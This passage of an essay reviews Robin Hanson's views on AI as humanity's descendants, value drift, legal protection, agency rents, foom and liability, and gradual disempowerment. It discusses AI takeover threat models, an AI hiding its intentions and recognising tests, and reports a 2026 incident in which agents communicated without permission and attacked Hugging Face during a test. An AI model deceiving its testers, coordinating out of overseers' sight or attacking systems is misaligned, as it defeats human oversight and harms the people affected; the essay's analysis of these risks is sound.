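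He then repeated his comparison with an Earth that bans anyone from leaving, but conceded that the ban might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. This exception seems to fit AI well. If the new territory is the space of possible minds, descendants with bodies and DNA are likely to do badly there.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of how ideas copy themselves and compete), makes a related objection. A human carries several lineages, including DNA, culture and gut bacteria, each with its own descendants. Hanson's definition is so broad that even the bacteria we excrete would count as our descendants. AIs would descend from our culture, not our DNA. When people resist AI, one lineage is resisting a rival, and natural selection gives it no reason to do otherwise.

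Hanson answers such objections in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, where he says he uses "descendant" literally. He explains that in the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is a later thing that an earlier one caused and that shares its tendency to cause more of the same. By this definition, a pebble that you kick into other pebbles leaves descendants, and so does a novel that inspires similar novels. Pebbles are poor descendants because they share little with you and soon stop rolling. He writes that descendants most deserve indulgence when they inherit more of our features, need our support most, do the least harm to our other descendants and are most likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards.

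The definition is coherent, but it is so broad that it includes pebbles, so being a descendant doesn't give anyone a reason to care about something. That reason has to come from Hanson's four criteria, one of which is doing little harm to other descendants. An AI that drove out human children would fail that criterion. Hanson therefore has to show that AIs are safe before he can call them worthy kin, and can't use kinship as evidence of their safety. Some of his readers objected that people love particular human beings and care about humanity for traits such as its capacity for experience, and that a technical definition does not oblige them to care about anything else.

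### Winning at natural selection

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, from May 2023, Hanson had looked for a deeper reason to care. He argued that people pick up values that work in the world they live in, and that these values give little guidance about very different worlds. To extend them, you have to decide which of the influences that made you are really you and which are errors. At one extreme, you could embrace every accident that ever affected your choices. At the other, you could see yourself as a product of natural selection, in genes and memes, with the core aim of continuing to win at it. Anything about you that won't help your descendants in the long run would then be an error. Hanson could find no principled position between these extremes and thought the first was hard to accept, so he leaned towards the second.

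A reader tested this claim with two futures. In one, your descendants have become small rodents without human intelligence, which friendly aliens carry across the galaxy and protect for millions of years. In the other, your descendants are intelligent people, but there are far fewer of them and the aliens keep them on Earth. The rodents do much better by the standard of natural selection, but the reader thought Hanson would prefer the people. Hanson could reply that the rodents inherit few of our features because they have lost our culture, but they would still have far more of our DNA than any AI. To rank them below AIs, he would have to say that thought and language matter more than bodies, which is the kind of middle position he could find no principle for. Another reader saw no inconsistency in admitting that your values are an accident of biology and history and still applying them to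 the far future.

In an earlier post, *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicted that after enough further evolution, our descendants would know, directly and abstractly, that they simply valued having more descendants. He called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew, and thought it applied to both biological and artificial descendants. The only way he could see to avoid this outcome was for a strong government of the whole civilisation to stop evolution, and he feared that such a civilisation would slowly rot. His prediction is hard to reconcile with his later picture of AIs that carry laughter, friendship and liberty into the future, since selection would keep those traits only while they helped AIs to multiply.

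### Controlling our descendants

Suppose Hanson is right about drift, and human values will change until the future is as worthless to us as one where a machine has turned everything into paperclips. Carlsmith argues that anyone who cares about the future then has a reason to control it more. Hanson's comparison is a reason to treat human and AI drift alike, and we can do that by worrying about both.

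Carlsmith does not want to freeze today's values, because people should leave room for moral progress that they would endorse after reflection. He also denies that influencing future people amounts to brainwashing them. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone who diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duty, has not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. He adds that training actual AIs raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

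Hanson reminds worriers that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not replace us with people more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost any creature, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad to have come into being with its own values. He would ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they had left our values alone. One traditional answer is that they would, because someone could have explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he would have seen that preserving it was a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. And if the Greeks would still be horrified after full reflection, their example supports the worry about AI.

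Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified our ancestors would be by the modern world. Lantz reports that Mowshowitz made the same point to Hanson. Mowshowitz thought an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock and approve of much of the modern world, and that someone who worshipped Apollo for practical reasons would stop when those reasons no longer applied. Hanson answered that the ancients would mind that we have abandoned their gods, stopped respecting family lineages, talk back to authority, and care more about romance than family devotion. He thinks arguments seldom change values, and that people mostly go along with the world around them. The abolition of slavery is the best-known example of a change in values, but it does not settle whether he is right, because historians still dispute how much it owed to moral argument and how much to economic change.

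Hanson has a better reply, which is that control would do too much harm. When Grace asked whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants forget what we care about, he said this seemed neither feasible nor fair. Parents let their children choose part of what they become, and he thought it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had tried to decide what all future computers could be like. He also fears that a civilisation able to keep its values from changing would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay. He would accept very weird descendants to avoid that. This is a serious objection to permanent control, but a much weaker one to spending a few decades learning how to shape the first powerful AIs. When Grace suggested delay, Hanson said only that it was unlikely to make a difference in the long run.

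### Cultural drift

Hanson himself has since become alarmed about human values because of cultural drift, by which he means change that selection no longer corrects. For most of history, cultures with harmful habits tended to starve, shrink or lose wars until others replaced them. Today there are fewer separate cultures, and they are rich and peaceful enough for harmful habits to last. His clearest example is falling fertility. In "Betrayed by Culture", which is excerpted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he wrote that he now sees his culture as broken and can't stay loyal to its norms. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Daniel Faggella interviewed Hanson about Hanson's warning that, without a radical change of course, the current world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive one will replace it. Hanson was still writing about the problem on Overcoming Bias in October 2026,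 a few weeks after a post called "Don't Other AIs".

Hanson wants people to steer culture. They would have to build more competent governments, come to value adaptation more, and learn to manage cultures, perhaps by practising on companies. He expects the change in values to be the hardest part. One alternative is to let capitalism run everything, so that competition weeds out bad habits, but most people hate the idea of extending it to fertility and government. Hanson thinks AI might avoid this resistance, because capitalism already runs most of the AI world. Cultural drift might therefore end soon after AIs replace humans wholesale in the economy. He has also written that he is a bit more optimistic about solving drift if human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilisation falls.

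This does not flatly contradict what he wrote in 2023, because someone whose core aim is to win at natural selection can accept strange descendants and still object to having too few. But it weakens his explanation of why other people fear AI. Hanson dislikes where human values are heading and wants to steer them, much as alignment researchers want to steer the values of AIs. He disagrees with them about which changes are bad, so he can hardly attribute their view to a fear of change in general. His remedy also works only for people who already accept AIs as descendants, since replacing humans with AIs would complete the decline in births for anyone who wants human grandchildren.

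"The demographic transition revisited", a separate post on the memetics blog that responds partly to Hanson's writing on drift, explains falling fertility differently. In biology, drift means change without selection, but here selection may be strong, because ideas spread by using time and resources that people would otherwise spend on babies. If so, culture is partly a parasite on the people who carry it, and an AI that had inherited it would not necessarily share human interests.

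*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives another reason to doubt that AI would cure drift. It argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. Once AIs can do the work and make the art more cheaply, institutions can grow without people flourishing, and those who resist replacing humans will lose out to those who don't. A culture of AIs could then be highly adaptive in Hanson's sense and still be bad for humans. Past drift would also be a poor guide to the future, because until now every culture has needed people to carry it.

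### What a successor would need

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander asked what a successor to humanity would have to be like, leaving ancestry aside. He began with a report that Google co-founder Larry Page had called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to digital life. Some people in the industry still hold such views. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), the journalist Laura Spinney described a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, all AI workers, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

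Alexander could imagine taking either side. He would be content if AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams settled the galaxy, made art we could not understand and remembered us fondly, but appalled if an unconscious machine turned the galaxy into paperclips.

He wanted a successor to be conscious, which may not come automatically with intelligence. He would also prefer many distinct individuals to one hive mind, and he hoped they would care about art, science and philosophy. Any goal will lead a machine to study physics, but a love of music may depend on quirks of the human brain that ruthless optimisation would remove. He did not expect humans to preserve these traits by merging with AIs, citing chess, where teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for only about ten years before the humans had nothing to add.

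Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson discussed some of this with Grace. Hanson thought there was little to say about consciousness, since nobody will ever see physical proof of it. He also suggested that makers could cheaply add an "experience" module to every AI, and guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for assistants that had experiences. Grace thought people might prefer assistants without them. But if nobody can prove that a machine is conscious, customers can only pay for one that seems conscious. Hanson answered that the easiest way to make a machine seem conscious might be to make it conscious. This is possible but would be very hard to check.

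Hanson dismissed the paperclip machine as a cartoon because no evolutionary setting would favour it, and he expected AIs to carry on human quarrels, such as the one between Plato and Aristotle, with real feeling. Carlsmith reads him as expecting competition to produce a diverse and interesting world, and asks whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better. He adds that Hanson does not usually say how alien would be too alien. Ancestry does not help to answer that, because conscious, curious and kind AIs would be good successors even if another species had built them, and descent from us would be no comfort if they had none of these qualities.

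Alexander would be troubled by a successor that took over by force, even if it had all the right qualities. He imagines a fleet of conscious aliens, with hopes and dreams like ours, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and he bets that even Page would side with the humans. He thinks this would not be prejudice, just as it would not have been racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. He would be most willing to accept AIs as successors if they did not want to replace us by force, and he doubts that AIs he could trust with the future will appear by default.

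## The claim that AIs are no more dangerous than future humans

Alexander's main condition for accepting AIs as successors was that they should not take over by force. Hanson thinks they would rarely have a good reason to try. He argues that people already live safely among strangers whose values they don't share, because law makes robbery and murder not worth the risk. This argument comes from economics, and he was making it before he began to write about othering.

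### Law before values

In October 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics undergraduates what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted them to be short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all his human privileges. Around the same time, two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both the students and the experts had missed something.

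Hanson compared the choice to emigration. Someone forced to emigrate wants a country where they can earn a living, buy things cheaply and be safe from thieves, and would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. A retiree choosing a country cares less about work but just as much about safety. Hanson thought humans would eventually be like the retiree, with little to sell to far more capable machines, but could still live well on their savings if the machines kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves.

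In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson used this argument against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that machines that valued science but were neutral about human existence would probably leave no humans alive in the long run. Hanson answered that people have three reasons to fear foreigners: an instinct against strangers, the prospect that richer people will outbid them, and war and theft. He thought that differing values mattered mainly to the instinct, and that the instinct is a poor guide to the modern world. Differing values can even reduce the risk of being outbid, since a neighbour who prefers mountains will not bid for your sea view. To guard against war and theft, he wanted humans and robots to live under the same institutions and to live intermingled, so that alliances would include members of both groups. He added that he was not saying robots' values make no difference.

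AIs' values greatly affect how good the future could be. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, contrasts trading with the world economy and living in one that wants above all to please you. But Hanson's argument is about safety, and trade would be enough to keep humans safe if the law held.

Hanson explained in Quillette why he expects it to hold. Most working adults could in principle band together, kill the retired and take their property. He doubts that kindness is the main thing stopping them. They fear punishment and disapproval, and they should also fear that a first "grabby" revolution would make it easier for a second one to target them.

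The example is less reassuring than it looks, because workers expect to be old one day and so have a selfish reason to protect the old, but no AI expects to become human. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast episode, Assadi proposes to repair the argument by giving AIs property rights, so that they come to rely on the same institutions as humans and, as Hanson argued in 2008, hesitate to break them. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it might then see the treatment of obsolete humans as a precedent for its own. This could work if AIs can't easily write a rule that protects old AIs and leaves humans out. But human societies have often written such rules, protecting the property of citizens while taking that of natives or slaves.

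Carlsmith thinks Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social pressure will still protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have something like human values from the fact that companies train them to fit into a human economy. Hanson doesn't need that conclusion if law is enough to protect humans, but law can protect them only while someone is able and willing to enforce it on their behalf.

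### Managers who cannot be watched

Hanson measures the problem of control by agency rents, economists' term for what an agent, such as a manager or an AI, takes for itself because the people it works for cannot fully watch or control it. For example, managers overpay themselves, and generals occasionally seize countries. Hanson calls a large company a superintelligence of sorts because it can already do far more than any one person, but competition keeps its managers' rents tolerable.

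In March 2023 Hanson accepted that AIs might be harder for humans to supervise, because they would be faster and culturally more distant. But he thought that rents two or four times as high as today's would still leave humans with "a rich and growing future". For example, if managers now take $5 of every $100 a firm earns and AIs would take $20, the owners' share would fall from $95 to $80. If the economy doubled every three months, the owners would make up the loss in less than a month. Some firms would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each firm would be a small part of the world.

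Hanson did not derive the figure of two to four. He wrote in Quillette that economic research does not support the idea that rents grow with the gap in intelligence between agent and owner. However, that research is about human agents, who are all of roughly similar intelligence, so it is weak evidence about the much wider gap that people worried about AI have in mind.

Hanson also relies on firms to test their products, because most failures hurt the firms and their customers. Readers of one reply to Hanson pointed out that ordinary software is badly tested. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the internet used, went unnoticed for about two years, and a flaw called Log4Shell lasted about seven. Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon notice if unhappy customers were leaving. One reader replied that an AI planning a takeover would be unlikely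 to drive customers away first. This seems right, because firms lose customers over failures that customers can see, and the most dangerous kind of AI would behave well until it no longer had to. Hanson responded to the concern about deception by saying that humans deceive too, which is why firms test people in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change. He did not show that the same methods would catch an AI that recognised the tests.

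Hanson takes a sudden loss of jobs more seriously than an AI revolt. He divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else. If AI took most jobs quickly, nearly everyone in the last group would lose most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve. Some people propose taxing local AI activity to pay everyone a basic income, but Hanson points out that most of the activity might be in other countries. He prefers insurance, backed by a worldwide portfolio of the assets AIs need, that would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs. One reader wondered whether the insurers would still be solvent if that happened.

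Hanson would also leave capable AIs free. Since anyone can copy an AI cheaply, competition would push AI wages down to about the cost of running one. An owner would therefore gain little by enslaving an AI and might provoke a rebellion.

### What foom would need

None of this would help against a single AI that outgrew everyone else. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a 2023 interview with the writer Richard Hanania, Hanson discussed Yudkowsky's example of a machine that is ordered to copy a strawberry exactly and wrecks the world in the process. Hanson said the example assumes there is only one such machine. If there were a million, he said, each would have to make its strawberry without angering the others. The reader of Carlsmith's essay who objected to treating AIs as a single team compared them to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight but do not think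 of themselves as a side. Another reader, who had watched Hanson debate, was less sure, because tens of millions of humans do act together as a country.

Hanson (2023) set out in *Foom Liability* what he thinks a deadly foom requires:

1. Someone gives an AI the task of improving itself.
2. It finds a new way to do so, which stays secret.
3. The improvement is huge.
4. It works across a very wide range of tasks.
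5. It keeps producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude.
6. The system becomes an agent that pursues goals of its own.
7. Its goals and actions have a wide scope.
8. Its values change radically as it grows.
9. Its owners notice nothing alarming, or fail to act, until it can hide its plans or resist them.

Hanson put the chance of such an outcome at "much less than one percent". Nine independent conditions would all hold about 1% of the time if each had a 60% chance, and about 39% of the time if each had a 90% chance. The result also depends heavily on whether the conditions are independent, and several clearly aren't. For example, a method that improves an AI's general ability to do research would probably be huge, broad and long-lasting at once. An AI that had become a capable agent would also be better at hiding things from its owners.

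Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts the chance of doom at around 50%, answered Hanson in 2023 by objecting to his habit of reasoning from past rates of change. Shapira argued that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity, you would work out the physics of the explosion, and it would be irrelevant that the bomb would change the economy faster than farming did. Similarly, he thinks a machine that plans well enough could build its own economy, whatever happened in earlier economies. He added that a powerful system that was not an agent would need only a small modification to become one.

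Hanson replied that Shapira had the order of events wrong, because a single AI becomes vastly smarter than all the others only after a foom. Its vast intelligence therefore can't explain why its owners missed the early stages. He also said that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating rates of progress. Both are good replies, but the first is weaker against an AI that is only somewhat smarter than its testers, since such an AI might still be able to fool them.

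When Hanson and Shapira debated in July 2024, they disagreed most about what made humans powerful. Hanson pointed out that people had large brains for about half a million years before progress became rapid, and he gave much of the credit to culture, which collects and spreads innovations. Shapira described culture as brains passing notes, a process that he said would take less than a millisecond inside one large AI. He cited AlphaZero, a program that learned to play superb chess from the rules alone, without centuries of human chess books. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times, whereas nobody can practise running a company or a war that way.

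In his conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, or evidence that human brains have an importantly different architecture from those of other primates. He thought research so far suggested that language and culture came from several modest improvements.

### Making near misses expensive

Hanson thinks foom is very unlikely, but he proposed a policy for people who disagree. He reasoned that for every AI that succeeds in taking over, many more would probably try and fail, or succeed but lack the ability to do existential damage. If courts punished these near misses severely, with higher penalties for closer misses, companies would work harder to prevent the worst case too.

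Hanson's formula in *Foom Liability* is D = (M + H) × F^N. D is the damages, H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm: self-improvement, agency, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring, greatly changed values, a fight for control against its owners, and theft from others. If M is $1 million, F is 3 and an AI does $10 million of harm, its owner would owe $33 million with one warning sign and about $8 billion with six.

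Hanson wanted this liability to be strict, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Courts already treat dynamite and pet tigers this way, because it is hard to say how much care is enough. He would also make companies carry insurance, since the damages could exceed everything they own. Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme helping if it were enforced worldwide, an unusual point of agreement between the two. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, supports punishing near misses for a similar reason, because after a real catastrophe the company would be bankrupt or there would be no working courts.

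The proposal works only if near misses happen before a disaster and someone detects them. An AI that hid its intentions well would produce no lawsuits until it acted. But the proposal does not require anyone to agree on the probability of doom, and it would give insurers a reason to study the risks.

### Losing control without foom

The objection in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, is more awkward for Hanson because it accepts nearly all of his picture. The paper assumes no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no conspiracy of AIs, but still concludes that humans could permanently lose control. It argues that institutions serve people only while they depend on people, and this argument also applies to law and property, on which Hanson relies.

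They argue first that businesses serve ordinary people because ordinary people have wages to spend. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AIs do the work, people no longer earn those wages. Governments have a similar incentive to serve ordinary people, because they need citizens to pay taxes and staff the police and army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by AIs would need its citizens even less.

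Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Using the state to redistribute wealth may only shift the problem from the economy to politics, because people who live on government payments have little leverage over the government.

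The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, fears a similar loss of influence. Motors replaced muscles, and electricity helped human brains handle more information, so the twentieth century created a large educated middle class, which may have helped democracy spread. But AI can replace human brains, especially in the office jobs that people did from home during the pandemic, and Myerson expects larger organisations with fewer people directing them. He therefore thinks extrapolating from earlier technology may mislead, which directly challenges Hanson's method.

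Hanson appears not to have answered *Gradual Disempowerment*, but he described much of the same future two years before it came out. He wrote in Quillette that AIs might slowly gain a larger share of the world's wealth by being more patient and productive, until humans were comfortable but no longer at the centre of civilisation. He noted that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position fairly. Hanson evidently finds it acceptable, so he and Kulveit disagree about relative disempowerment mostly because their values differ.

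Their disagreement about absolute disempowerment is factual. In his reply to Chalmers, Hanson observed that when cars arrived, most horses could no longer earn enough to live on. Humans, unlike horses, could own shares and land, and he thought modest savings would support many descendants. One defender of the *Gradual Disempowerment* argument doubts that ordinary people could hold a fair slice of an economy changing so fast, or that their property rights would stay secure. Hanson's job-loss insurance would help with the first problem but not the second, because a policy is worth nothing if the courts stop enforcing it.

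### AI progress and conduct up to late 2026

Hanson's expectation that no project would get far ahead has held up well so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best public closed ones, which suggests that secrets do not last long. These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. A three-month gap could also matter more in the economy that Hanson expects, which might double every month, because a rival that far behind would be three doublings behind.

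His predictions about timing have held up less well. In April 2023 he wrote that AIs had "a long way to go" before they would have a big economic impact, and in the 2024 debate he still thought AI with human abilities could be a century away. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hanson measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines have taken, and some evidence supports his distrust of other measures. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even benchmarks built from realistic job tasks poorly predict when AI can do whole jobs. When Epoch tested six recent models on its own work in November, none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Whole jobs are harder for AI than benchmark scores suggest, but a century looks like far too long an estimate.

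Hanson would find it harder to explain an incident in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hanson had expected AIs to be no better than humans at coordinating, and firms to catch dangerous behaviour by testing, but here hundreds of agents coordinated during a test. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so they do not seem to have been uniting against humanity. Because they came from one company, the incident gives little evidence about whether rival companies' AIs would join forces. But it shows that AIs can act together against outsiders without any loyalty to AIs as a group.

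Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Good behaviour in ordinary use may therefore not reveal an AI's values. This weakens the case for Hanson's confidence in testing, because a firm can't test every context. It does not show that AIs have hidden hostile goals, since a system can behave inconsistently without having any particular goal.

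In 2023 Hanson advised people to work harder on control once they could see "concrete serious control problems". Such problems are now visible, so by his standard people should already be working harder on control.

The July attack may also test his faith in liability. It resembles the near misses he had in mind, and on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over it. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so a court may have to decide how much care was enough, a question Hanson wanted strict liability to avoid. A near miss can thus bring an AI company into court within four months, but whether the prospect of such suits makes companies more careful depends on what the courts decide and how much they award.
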